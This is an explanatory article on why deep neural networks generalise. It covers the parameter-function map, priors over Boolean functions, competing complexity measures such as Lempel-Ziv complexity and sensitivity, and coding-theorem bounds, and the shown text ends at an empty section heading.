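# Simplicity bias in deep networks: the parameter-function map as an Occam prior

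## The parameter-function map and the prior over functions

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, passes it through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear steps, and returns an output, such as the label "cat". A training algorithm, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts with random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs match the known labels of a training set. Generalisation is the network's success on inputs outside that set, and researchers estimate it with a separate test set.

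Many settings of a network's weights produce the same labels, and some labellings come from far more settings than others. Since 2018, a group around the Oxford physicist Ard Louis has argued that this imbalance is the main reason large networks generalise. In their view, the labellings that come from many settings are simple, and simple labellings tend to be correct for real data.

### The random-label experiment

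Large networks usually have more weights than training examples. Such models are traditionally expected to overfit, meaning that they reproduce the accidents of their training data and predict badly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that this expectation was far from the facts. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one, which left no connection between images and labels to learn. An Inception-type network with 1,649,402 weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. It scored 9.78% on the test images, about the same as guessing.

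Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy and scored 85.75% on the test images. In both runs the researchers used neither of the usual remedies against overfitting, which are adding altered copies of the images and penalising large weights. Using both remedies raised the test score with true labels only to 89.05%. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, a full-sized Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning.

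The two CIFAR-10 runs differ only in their labels. They use the same architecture, number of weights and training algorithm, so none of these can explain by itself why one run generalises and the other does not. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can memorise any n examples with d input numbers each, whatever outputs they are assigned. For their version of CIFAR-10, that is roughly 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

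Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the model class has low capacity, meaning it cannot fit arbitrary labels. It gives no useful guarantee for a class that can fit random labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the theorems remain true and do not rule out generalisation by a high-capacity model. But deep networks don't meet the theorems' conditions, so something else must explain why they generalise.

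### Counting the functions that fit

A much smaller problem shows how many functions can fit the training data perfectly. A Boolean function of seven bits has 2^7 = 128 possible inputs and assigns each an output of 0 or 1, so there are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. If a learner sees the correct outputs for 64 of the inputs, the other 64 outputs are still undetermined. This means 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, fit the training data perfectly, but only one of them is correct on all 128 inputs.

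A learner that picks uniformly among the functions that fit the training data does no better than chance on unseen inputs. For any unseen input, half of these functions output 1 and half output 0, whatever the training data were, so the learner gets 32 of the 64 unseen inputs right on average. Fewer than one in two trillion of these functions make five or fewer mistakes. More training data does not help, because even after 127 examples two functions still fit, and they disagree about the one remaining input.

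In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, or about 2,000 weights, for this seven-input problem. They checked that it can express almost all of the 2^128 functions, including most of the bad ones. If such a network beats chance after 64 examples, something must make it arrive at some of the fitting functions much more often than at others.

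A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to choose one function over another when the data rule out neither. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish this from regularisation, which gives up some fit to the training data in exchange for a less complex model. In their usage, inductive bias selects among models that all fit the training data perfectly, called interpolating solutions.

No bias helps on every problem. Averaged over all 2^128 possible targets, every learner scores 50% on the unseen inputs, because each way of filling in the unseen outputs is correct equally often. *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor*, a University of Oxford commentary on the work of Louis's group, acknowledges that neural networks also do no better than guessing over all Boolean functions. Any explanation based on inductive bias must therefore also claim that the targets people care about are of the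 sort the bias favours.

### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues introduced the term *parameter-function map* for the map M from a complete list of a network's weights, θ, to the function M(θ) that the network computes with them. SGD updates θ, but generalisation depends only on M(θ).

Now draw the weights at random from some fixed distribution p(θ), without any training. The probability that the network computes a given function f is

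P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ,

where the bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The integral runs over all settings of the weights and adds up the probability of those that give f. This is the *prior over functions*. It is also a volume. If p is uniform over a box, P(f) is the fraction of the box that f occupies; if p is a Gaussian bell curve, as is more usual, settings near the centre count for more.

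The smallest possible case can be done by hand. Let the network have one weight w and one constant b, and let it output 1 when wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Allow only two inputs, x = 0 and x = 1, and draw w and b uniformly between −1 and 1. There are four functions, and each takes up a region of the square of possible (w, b) pairs:

| Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 | Settings that give it | P(f) |
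|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 and w + b ≤ 0 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1 | b > 0 and w + b > 0 | 3/8 |
| 0 | 1 | b ≤ 0 and w + b > 0 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | b > 0 and w + b ≤ 0 | 1/8 |

The two constant functions come up three times as often as the other two. This preference arises without being deliberately built in, because b affects both outputs of wx + b, while w affects only one. P(f) depends on both the architecture and the distribution over its weights, so a different distribution could change the fractions.

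### What f leaves out

In this literature, f is a table of a network's thresholded outputs on a stated, finite list of inputs. The network computes a real number for each input, and the threshold turns that number into a label, say 1 if it is positive and 0 if not. Chris Mingard, one of Louis's co-authors, explains the reason for thresholding in *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*. Almost any small change to a weight alters the raw output a little, so hardly any two weight settings give exactly the same real-valued function, and there would be almost no repeats to count. The labels usually stay the same after a small change, so a whole region of weight space shares one table. His example is a network that sorts 100 images of handwritten digits into odd and even, where f is one of 2^100 possible tables, or about 10^30.

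The table covers every possible input when there are seven Boolean inputs, but only a tiny sample when the inputs are images. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) takes f to be the labels on the training and test images of one experiment, and describes this as a coarse-graining of the function on all possible images. Two networks with the same f may label every other image differently. P(f) also depends on which images are listed, because adding one splits each two-class table into two, one for each label the new image might get, and divides the old probability between them. The table doesn't record how a network arrives at its entries, so a network that memorised them and one that worked them out by a rule would count as the same f.

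### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior, the probability of each function once the training data are in. It needs a likelihood, which measures how well a function accounts for the data. When only perfect fits count, the likelihood is 1 for a function that gets every training example right and 0 for any other. Call the set of fitting functions U. The posterior for a training set S is then

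P(f | S) = P(f) / P(U) if f belongs to U, and 0 otherwise.

P(U), which statisticians call the marginal likelihood, is the probability that random weights fit the whole training set, or equivalently the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit it. Because P(U) is the same for every f, conditioning on the training set rules out the functions that don't fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. For example, if f was a million times as probable as g under random weights, and both fit, f is still a million times as probable as g.

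Suppose the training set in the two-input example contains only the input x = 0, with output 1. Two functions fit this data: the constant function, with prior probability 3/8, and the function that outputs 0 at x = 1, with prior probability 1/8. Their posterior probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, so the network outputs 1 at the unseen input x = 1 with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 under a uniform choice between the two. This improves accuracy if the true function is constant and reduces it otherwise.

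A training method called *guess and check* samples from exactly this posterior. It draws random weights repeatedly until a draw fits every training example, which is far too slow for networks of ordinary size. SGD works differently and need not reach functions in the same proportions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues test where the inductive bias comes from by comparing how often SGD finds each function with that function's posterior probability. If the two roughly match, the parameter-function map is the main source of the bias; a large mismatch would point to SGD.

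The forum post *A brief note on simplicity bias* points out that even if each simple function is more probable than each complex one, a random draw can still usually give a complex function, because there are so many of them. The seven-input problem has two constant functions and about 2.4 × 10^37 balanced functions, which output equally many 0s and 1s. If each constant function were 10^30 times as probable as each balanced one, random weights would still produce a balanced function about ten million times as often as a constant one. Random draws therefore favor simple functions only if P(f) falls fast enough as complexity rises to make up for the growing number of functions.

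### Two questions about generalisation

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, argue that people conflate two questions about generalisation. The first is why networks with so much capacity generalise at all. The second is why some networks that generalise do better than others, which practitioners mostly want to know when they adjust an architecture or a learning rate.

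Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network and a plain fully connected network on CIFAR-10. The plain network had three hidden layers and 1,735,178 weights, slightly more than Inception. Without regularisation, both fitted every true training label, but Inception scored 86% on the test images and the plain network scored 52.39%. Guessing gives 10%. These results raise two separate questions, why even the plain network generalises well enough to beat guessing and why Inception generalises better.

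The argument from P(f) addresses why networks generalise at all. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore set aside SGD's particular contribution, citing experiments in which plain gradient descent generalised within a few percentage points of SGD. The University of Oxford commentary concedes that a general bias towards simplicity is too broad to explain fully why certain architectures beat others on particular data, and suggests looking at symmetries, such as a cat remaining a cat when it moves across the picture. Mingard, Rees and colleagues call the question of why some architectures do better "2nd-order", which makes it sound minor, but in the figures above it accounts for 33 percentage points, compared with 42 for the question of why networks generalise at all.

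### Which kind of simplicity

Papers describe the frequent functions in different ways, and their descriptions may not pick out the same functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues describe them as having low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the function's table. *Neural Redshift* (2024) describes a bias of weight space towards low-frequency functions, which change slowly as the input changes. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) says that several related papers use some notion of smoothness as a tractable proxy for complexity.

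Calling a function "simple" invokes the authority of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of whole classes of models. They know of no comparable theorem for a single function, and they add that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. In their view, the word "simple" is being used where an argument is needed.

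The central question is what "simple" means in these results. Random weights might tend to produce functions with short programs in general, including algorithms that give the right answer on inputs unlike any in the training set. Or they might tend to produce only smooth, low-frequency functions, which give similar outputs for similar inputs.

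## What makes a function simple, and where the measures disagree

Most measures of a function's simplicity start from its table of outputs. For a function of seven bits, the outputs for the 128 inputs, taken in numerical order from 0000000 to 1111111, form a string of 128 zeros and ones. Some measures depend on repeated patterns in that string, and others depend on whether inputs that differ in a single bit get the same output.

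### Short programs

To define Kolmogorov complexity exactly, fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. Then

K_U(f) = the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print the table of f.

Any regularity that a program can exploit, such as repetition, symmetry or an arithmetic rule, lowers K. No algorithm can compute K for every table, because some candidate programs run forever and no general method identifies them all. Finding a program that outputs the table gives an upper bound on K, but failing to find a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists.

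K depends on the choice of universal computer U, but only up to a constant. U can run any program written for another universal computer V if a translator comes first, so K_U(f) ≤ K_V(f) + c, where c is the length of the translator and is the same for every f. A translator in the other direction gives the matching inequality. The constant hardly matters for a table with a billion entries, but it can be larger than K itself for a table with 128. One could design a universal computer on which the one-bit program 0 prints a chosen table and every other program starts with an extra 1. The chosen table would then have a complexity of one bit, and no other table's complexity would rise by more than one bit.

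Counting arguments hold in every language. Fewer than 2^118 programs are shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^128 tables have a program that short. Claims about how program length grows with the number of input bits n also hold in every language. For example, parity outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. The same few instructions compute it for any n, so its program grows only with the number of digits needed to write n, while its table has 2^n entries.

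### Repeated patterns

Lempel-Ziv complexity replaces the search over all programs with a single compression scheme. Louis's group uses a version based on a 1976 algorithm, LZ76. As *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) explains, the algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each made of the longest match with the text so far plus one new symbol. It cuts the string 010101…01 into three words: 0, 1, and all the rest, which repeats what came before.

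Valle Pérez and colleagues count the words reading forwards and backwards and convert the average into an approximate number of bits:

K_LZ = log₂(L) × (words forwards + words backwards) / 2,

where L is the length of the string. They set the value for a constant string to log₂(L). With 128 entries the logarithm is 7, so 010101…01 has a K_LZ of 21.

LZ complexity misses any regularity that doesn't show up as repeated stretches of text. Valle Pérez and colleagues give the digits of π as an example. The first 128 binary digits after the point break into 21 words when read forwards, about as many as a sequence of 128 coin flips does, although a short program can print any number of digits of π.

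It also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not part of the function. A function that copies the first input bit has a table of 64 0s followed by 64 1s, and a K_LZ of 21. Copying the fourth bit is the same function with the input bits renamed, but its table alternates between eight 0s and eight 1s and has a K_LZ of 28. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible for simple orderings such as the numerical one.

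### Unbalanced outputs, formulas and circuits

If a fraction p of the inputs gives output 1, the entropy of the function is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a function's outputs is 0 for a constant function and 1 bit when the outputs are evenly split. Valle Pérez and colleagues call it a fundamental but weak measure, because it does not depend on which inputs give which output.

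Low entropy guarantees a short description. There are 264,566,400 tables with exactly five 1s, so picking out one of them takes about 28 bits, plus at most 8 to state the number of 1s. Such a table is also insensitive to changes in the input, because few inputs are next to a 1. But a short description doesn't guarantee low entropy. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* gives the example of 010101…, which has high entropy and low LZ complexity.

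The size of a formula is another measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues used the standard Quine-McCluskey algorithm to reduce each function to a small "sum of products", a list of terms joined by OR, where each term joins some inputs or their negations by AND. They then counted the operations in the result. The majority function, which outputs 1 when at least four of the seven bits are 1, needs 35 terms, one for each set of four bits. Parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of bits are 1, needs 64 terms of seven bits each. None of these terms can merge, because any two inputs with an odd number of 1s differ in at least two bits.

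Circuit size is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes the function, given a fixed list of gate types. Unlike a formula, a circuit can use an intermediate result more than once. Circuit size depends on which gates are allowed. Parity of seven bits takes six gates if one gate type outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, while its sum of products uses 447 ANDs and ORs, not counting negations. A small circuit always has a short description, but a short program may run for a long time and so need a large circuit.

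### Sensitivity and frequency

The sensitivity of f at an input x is the number of single-bit changes to x that change the output:

s(f, x) = the number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped).

Average sensitivity is the mean of s(f, x) over all inputs and ranges from 0 to the number of input bits. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. A function that uses only k of its input bits has an average sensitivity of at most k.

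Frequency seems to be a different idea, but for Boolean functions it gives the same number. Write the outputs as +1 and −1. Then f is a weighted sum of simple waves, one for each set S of input positions:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), where χ_S(x) is the product of (2x_i − 1) over the positions i in S.

This is the form in *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026). Each factor is +1 or −1, so χ_S is, up to sign, the parity of the bits in S. The coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs, and the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. The number of positions in S is the degree of the wave, and it plays the part of frequency, since a wave over many positions changes sign with a change to any of them. A theorem in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) then gives

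average sensitivity = Σ |S| f̂(S)²,

which is the average degree when each wave counts in proportion to its squared coefficient. An insensitive Boolean function is therefore a low-frequency one, and the reverse.

The highest degree with a nonzero coefficient is a much cruder measure than the average degree. It is 7 for both majority and parity on seven bits, even though their average degrees are far apart. Majority has 68% of its weight on degree 1 and about 10% on degree 7, while parity has all of its weight on degree 7.

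Networks with real-valued inputs and outputs need a different version. *Neural Redshift* evaluates a network on a regular grid of inputs, decomposes the result into sine waves and averages their frequencies, weighted by the size of each wave's coefficient. It also uses a polynomial version, in which the polynomial's order replaces frequency, and a Lempel-Ziv measure that counts the entries in the compression dictionary.

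### Five functions of seven bits

For most of these functions, the measures can be worked out by hand:

| Function | Entropy (bits) | K_LZ | Terms in smallest sum of products | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the first bit | 1 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 70 | 35 | 2.19 |
| Parity | 1 | 91 | 64 | 7 |
| Typical random table | nearly 1 | about 150 | fewer than 64 | about 3.5 |

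A single flip can change the majority function's output only when the input has three or four 1s. There are 70 such inputs, and each has four flips that change the output, so the average sensitivity is 70 × 4 / 128 = 2.19. Any flip changes parity, so parity's sensitivity is 7 at every input. In a random table, each flip changes the output half the time.

The measures disagree about parity. Its entropy is the same as majority's and almost the same as a random function's, but its LZ complexity is well below a random function's. Parity is more complex than a random function by both average sensitivity and sum-of-products size. No function of seven bits has a higher average sensitivity, and parity's sum of products is long because none of its 1s are neighbours that can merge, while most of the 1s in a random function's table have neighbours they can merge with.

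Parity's table compresses because it is the beginning of the Thue-Morse sequence, 0110100110010110…. *Cyclic Complexity of Words* (2014) gives a short rule for generating the sequence, which starts with 0 and repeatedly replaces every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10. Seven rounds give all 128 entries of the seven-bit table. The sequence also has few distinct blocks, with at most 160 of length 20 out of about a million possible, by a bound in *Generalized Thue-Morse Continued Fractions* (2013). As the number of input bits rises from five to six to seven, the table doubles in length each time, but the LZ76 word count only rises from 9 to 11 to 13.

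A single program can compute both majority and parity. It counts the 1s in the input and writes the count as a three-digit binary number, from 000 to 111. The first digit is 1 when the count is at least four, which is majority. The last digit is 1 when the count is odd, which is parity. A circuit of four standard adders, with five gates each, computes the same count, so neither function needs more than 20 gates, and six are enough for parity. Both functions therefore have small circuits and short programs of almost the same length, but majority is fairly smooth while parity is as far from smooth as a function can be.

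### Smooth functions with long descriptions

The mismatch also goes the other way. A weighted vote multiplies each of the seven bits by its own weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* includes a proof that, with an odd number of inputs, majority has the highest average sensitivity of any function in which changing a 0 to a 1 never turns the output from 1 to 0. A weighted vote has this property if its weights are positive. If a weight is negative, swapping 0 and 1 for that input restores the property without changing the average sensitivity. So every weighted vote of seven bits has an average sensitivity of at most 2.19, the value for majority.

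There are 8,378,070,864 weighted votes of seven bits, so by the counting argument, nearly three quarters of them need programs of at least 31 bits in any language. A 31-bit program is still much shorter than a 128-bit table, but the gap between smoothness and program length widens for larger functions.

A majority vote with 20 voters can break each tie by a separate coin flip, with the results recorded in a fixed list. Ties occur for 184,756 of the 1,048,576 inputs, so most functions made this way need a description of about 184,756 bits. At each tied input, exactly ten of the 20 possible single-vote changes alter the output, whichever way the coin fell, so the average sensitivity is always 3.52. The average sensitivity of a random function of 20 bits averages 10, while that of parity, which a program of a few lines can compute, is 20.

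Bhattamishra and colleagues state that functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that the converse does not always hold. For the tie-breaking vote, the complexity is low only compared with a random table. The list of ties is about 18% as long as the full table, and this share shrinks slowly as the number of voters grows. Under the stricter condition that sensitivity stays below a fixed limit at *every* input, the function can depend on only a limited number of bits, which guarantees a short description.

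### How well the measures agree

In an appendix, Valle Pérez and colleagues compared five measures on the functions their seven-input network produced in 100 million random draws of its weights. Three were LZ complexity, entropy and the size of the sum of products. The other two were the *critical sample ratio*, which is the share of inputs with at least one neighbour that gets a different output, and *generalisation complexity*, which is the share of one-bit flips that change the output plus the share of two-bit flips that do.

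They concluded that the measures all correlate but differ in how well they detect regularity. Their evidence is a grid of scatter plots, and the text gives no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how closely the measures agree. They said it "remains an open question" which measures best capture real-world regularity.

The comparison is also limited because random weights produced all of its functions. Functions that random weights rarely produce had little chance to appear, and those may be the ones on which the measures disagree. The five functions in the table show how much the measures can differ. The critical sample ratio is 1 for parity and also 1 for copying a single bit, since every input has a neighbour with the other value of that bit. Generalisation complexity is 1 for parity, because every one-bit flip changes the output and no two-bit flip does. It is also about 1 for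 a random truth table, where about half of the one-bit flips and half of the two-bit flips change the output.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, take the correlations as a sign that their results on Boolean functions do not depend much on the choice of measure. They note that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet compared the measures on popular image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Neural Redshift* reports close correlations between frequency, polynomial order and compressibility in random networks, but also finds that different network designs produce distinctive visual patterns that none of these measures capture.

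Erturk and colleagues sampled 200-bit strings so that every level of complexity was equally represented, without depending on any particular source of examples. Uniform sampling would have missed the simple strings, since almost every string of a given length is close to maximally complex. In their sample, LZ76 agreed closely with context tree weighting, a method that predicts each bit from the bits before it. LZ78, a later Lempel-Ziv scheme, agreed less well with the block decomposition method, which looks up short blocks in a catalogue of outputs from small computing machines. Each of these last two measures rated some strings as simple that the other rated as complex.

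Their results also show that Lempel-Ziv schemes aren't interchangeable. In uniformly sampled strings, flipping one bit changed both the LZ76 and LZ78 values by 3.0 on average. When every complexity level was equally represented, the average change was 7.8 for LZ76 and 36 for LZ78. Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most about log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits plus a constant, because a program for the old string can be turned into one for the new string by specifying which bit to flip. Much of the jump in LZ78 therefore probably comes from the scheme itself.

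### Why a correlation with LZ complexity is not enough

Suppose random weights were biased towards insensitive functions but not towards short programs as such. The frequent functions would still tend to have compressible tables. Neighbouring inputs would usually share an output, and many neighbours are close together in the numerical list, so the output string would contain long runs and repeated blocks. A plot of P(f) against LZ complexity would slope downwards under either bias, so the slope alone can't distinguish them.

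De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, prove that wide random networks tend to produce functions whose output changes only after many input bits have changed. In their view, this explains why the tables in the results of Valle Pérez and colleagues compress so well, but it does not make every function with a compressible table likely. Their example is parity, which has a short program but is almost never produced by random networks.

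Valle Pérez and colleagues ruled out the explanation that LZ complexity matters only because it tracks entropy, which measures the balance of 0s and 1s in a function's outputs. They trained networks on target functions that all had an entropy of exactly 1 bit, and the networks still made more errors on targets with higher LZ complexity. But the errors also rose with generalisation complexity, which depends on neighbouring inputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the errors depend on program length or smoothness.

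They also found that networks did well on some non-random functions with the highest possible LZ complexity, and suggested that the bias follows a stronger notion of complexity than LZ. That notion could be closer to Kolmogorov complexity, or it could equally be sensitivity, which doesn't depend on the order of the inputs and so can capture regularities that a left-to-right reading misses.

Mingard and colleagues used two functions of five bits as training targets, with the tables 0011 and 1001, each repeated eight times. The first copies the fourth input bit, and the second outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal. Both have an entropy of 1 bit, and both tables break into four words in either direction, so K_LZ is 20 for each, but the average sensitivity is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Mingard and colleagues describe the second as a simple function that the network has difficulty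 producing, and it never appeared in 100 million random draws. Its absence shows that low LZ complexity is not enough to make a function common. It doesn't show that the network avoids this function, because a uniform choice among all 2^32 functions of five bits would probably have missed it too.

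## The coding-theorem argument

The theoretical argument that frequent functions are simple starts from a theorem about random computer programs. Leonid Levin proved the theorem in 1974, building on work by Ray Solomonoff. Louis's group adapted it to maps that are far less powerful than a universal computer, including the parameter-function map.

### Levin's coding theorem

Suppose coin flips supply the program for a universal computer, one bit at a time. The computer accepts only programs that mark their own end, so no valid program is the beginning of another, and the flips spell out any particular program of l bits with probability 2^(−l). Let P(x) be the probability that the computer prints x and stops. Levin's coding theorem is

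2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where the constant c is the same for every x. The left half is easy to see. The shortest program for x has K(x) bits, so the flips spell it out with probability 2^(−K(x)), and any other program that prints x only adds to the total. The right half is harder to prove, because a great many longer programs also print x. Levin showed that together they raise P(x) by no more than a constant factor. If one string's shortest program is 20 bits shorter than another's, the first string is about a million times as probable, give or take that factor.

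The theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because a network computes its output in a fixed number of steps and no setting of its weights lets it run arbitrary programs. K is also uncomputable, and c is unknown in practice. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a version of the upper bound that holds for maps less powerful than a universal computer.

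### Naming an output by its probability

Take any computable map M from a finite set of inputs to a set of outputs, and draw the input at random. For a neural network, the input is a complete list of weights, rounded to finite precision, and the output x is the whole table of a function. Let n measure the size of the input set, for example the number of bits in each input. The derivation describes x in four steps:

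1. Run M on every possible input and record the fraction P(x) that leads to each output. This could take longer than the age of the universe, but K counts only the length of a program and ignores its running time.
2. Lay the outputs end to end along a line from 0 to 1, in a fixed order, and give each one a segment of length P(x).
3. Pick out x by writing the binary digits of a point in its segment, stopping once the digits settle which segment it is. A standard method, the Shannon-Fano-Elias code, needs about log₂(1/P(x)) + 1 digits.
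4. Combine the digits with descriptions of M and n to get a program that prints x.

The shortest program for x can't be longer than this one, so

K(x) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + K(M) + K(n) + c.

Rearranging this gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + K(M) + K(n) + c). If the fixed terms K(M) + K(n) + c total 300 bits, an output with probability 2^(−10) has a program of at most about 310 bits, and an output whose shortest program has 1,000 bits has a probability of at most 2^(−700). The argument works because a short program can generate the complete list of outputs even when most of those outputs have no short program of their own.

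To get a formula they could test, Dingle and colleagues replaced K with a computable estimate K̃, usually LZ complexity, and absorbed the unknown constants into two numbers, a and b:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b).

They estimate a as log₂ of the number of outputs divided by the largest value of K̃. With b = 0, their default, the ceiling for the most complex outputs then equals the average probability of an output. The seven-input network has 2^128 possible outputs. Using 150, the K_LZ of a typical random table, as a rough maximum gives a ≈ 0.85. The ceiling is then about 2^(−6) for a constant function, 2^(−60) for majority and 2^(−78) for parity. True program length would give majority and parity nearly the same ceiling, since a short program can compute either one. The factor of about 260,000 between their ceilings comes from using LZ complexity.

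### The conditions, and whether networks meet them

Dingle and colleagues expect the formula to work under five conditions:

- The map is simple, meaning that K(M) + K(n) is much smaller than K(x) for a typical output.
- There are many more inputs than outputs.
- There are many outputs.
- The map is nonlinear.
- The map does not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π.

The derivation itself needs only a simple map. Having many inputs per output allows P(x) to vary. Dingle and colleagues require nonlinearity because they find that linear maps can't favour any output. A large number of outputs makes the constants matter less. The condition on pseudorandom outputs is needed because K̃ would overestimate their complexity.

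Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the parameter-function map qualifies. A short procedure describes it by reading the list of weights, putting them into the architecture and evaluating the network on every input. The length of this description grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits n, whereas a typical function takes 2^n bits to describe. There are also far more weight settings than functions. If each of the roughly 2,000 weights in the seven-input network takes 32 bits, there are about 2^64,000 settings for 2^128 functions.

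The requirement that the map be simple is a real restriction. Dingle and colleagues tested a map that multiplies a 32-bit input by a 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s, then thresholds each number to 0 or 1. Over half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but an output's frequency was unrelated to its complexity. The matrix holds 1,024 random entries, far more information than a 32-bit output, so the particular entries drawn determine which outputs are common. They then built 20 × 20 matrices from a single row, shifted by one place each time, and found simplicity bias only when that row was simple.

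The random-matrix map resembles one layer of a network with fixed weights. In the parameter-function map, however, the weights are the input, so their randomness does not lengthen the map's description.

### The cost of describing the network

For small networks, the additive constant in the bound may be too large for the bound to be informative. A program of little more than 128 bits can produce the table of any seven-bit function by listing its entries. If describing the network and the decoding procedure takes that many bits, the upper bound on P(f) is at least 1 for every function and rules out nothing. In an ordinary programming language, the description would probably take thousands of bits. Using a universal computer with built-in instructions for neural networks would shorten it, but would also change which functions count as simple.

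Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove the result only for large outputs, but they conjecture that it also holds approximately for much smaller ones. A function of 20 bits, for example, has a table of over a million entries, which is large enough that a few thousand bits of description would hardly matter.

Treating the network as given avoids counting the bits needed to describe it. Let K(x | M, n) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given M and n. Then P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | M, n) + c) for every computable map, even the random matrix. But this is a much weaker claim, because it only means that a network's frequent functions are easy to describe to someone who already has the network.

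Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a convolutional network's labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Uncompressed, those images take about 25 million bits, while a two-class labelling of them takes 1,000. A map that includes the images is far more complex than its outputs, so the bound can only concern programs that receive the images as input, without counting them toward program length. A labelling can then be simple because a short program computes it from the pixels, even if the string of labels looks random.

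Fitting a and b to data also weakens the test. Dingle and colleagues could often predict the slope a, but they had to fit it for one of their simple matrix maps, where the formula worked poorly. A fitted line can still fail, because a frequent function with high LZ complexity would lie far above it. Valle Pérez and colleagues found no such function in their samples, and they cite this as support for the condition on pseudorandom outputs, which they call perhaps the least understood of the five. Their main evidence for this condition is therefore the pattern the argument is supposed to explain.

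### Simple outputs with low probability

The bound limits P(x) only from above, so frequent outputs must be simple, but simple outputs may still be rare. Levin's theorem also gives a lower bound, because a universal computer can run the shortest program for x. A weaker map may have no equivalent input. For example, a perceptron, a network with a single threshold unit, can't output 1 exactly when its first two input bits differ, whatever its weights, so that function has probability zero even though it has a very short program.

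Rare simple outputs occur in other maps too. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) used standard folding software to compute how all of the roughly one billion 15-letter RNA sequences fold. The sequences produce only 346 patterns of bonds. Two symmetric patterns had the same estimated complexity, but one was about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer pattern has several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to form. The paper also covers finite state transducers, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states that read one string and write another. These machines rarely produce a run of 0s followed by an equally long run of 1s, because they have too little memory to count the 0s.

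Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found rare simple outputs in essentially every map they looked at. They measured how much this weakens predictions by guessing that the simpler of two outputs was more probable. When random inputs generated the pairs, the guess was right 78% to 82% of the time across four maps. When they picked both outputs uniformly from the known outputs, accuracy for the transducer, the only map they had sampled thoroughly, fell to 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

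The problem remains even on a universal machine if the random input isn't a program. Alaskandarani and Dingle point out that a desktop computer can run any program, but when it runs RNA-folding software on random sequences, some simple patterns still hardly ever appear in the output. A network's random weights are likewise data for one fixed procedure.

Louis's group answers with a statistical lower bound. Any n-bit input i can be named by its output x together with its position among the inputs that lead to x. There are P(x) · 2^n of those, so the position takes n − log₂(1/P(x)) bits. It follows that

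log₂(1/P(x)) ≤ K(x) + [n − K(i)] + c,

where all the complexities treat the map as given. A simple output can therefore be rare only if every input that produces it has a description much shorter than n bits. Few inputs do, so outputs that fall at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, that is one in 512.

This shows that most random draws produce functions whose probability is near the upper bound, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular simple function is near its own bound. Parity could fall 40 bits below its bound without noticeably affecting the total.

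### A bound that holds without bias

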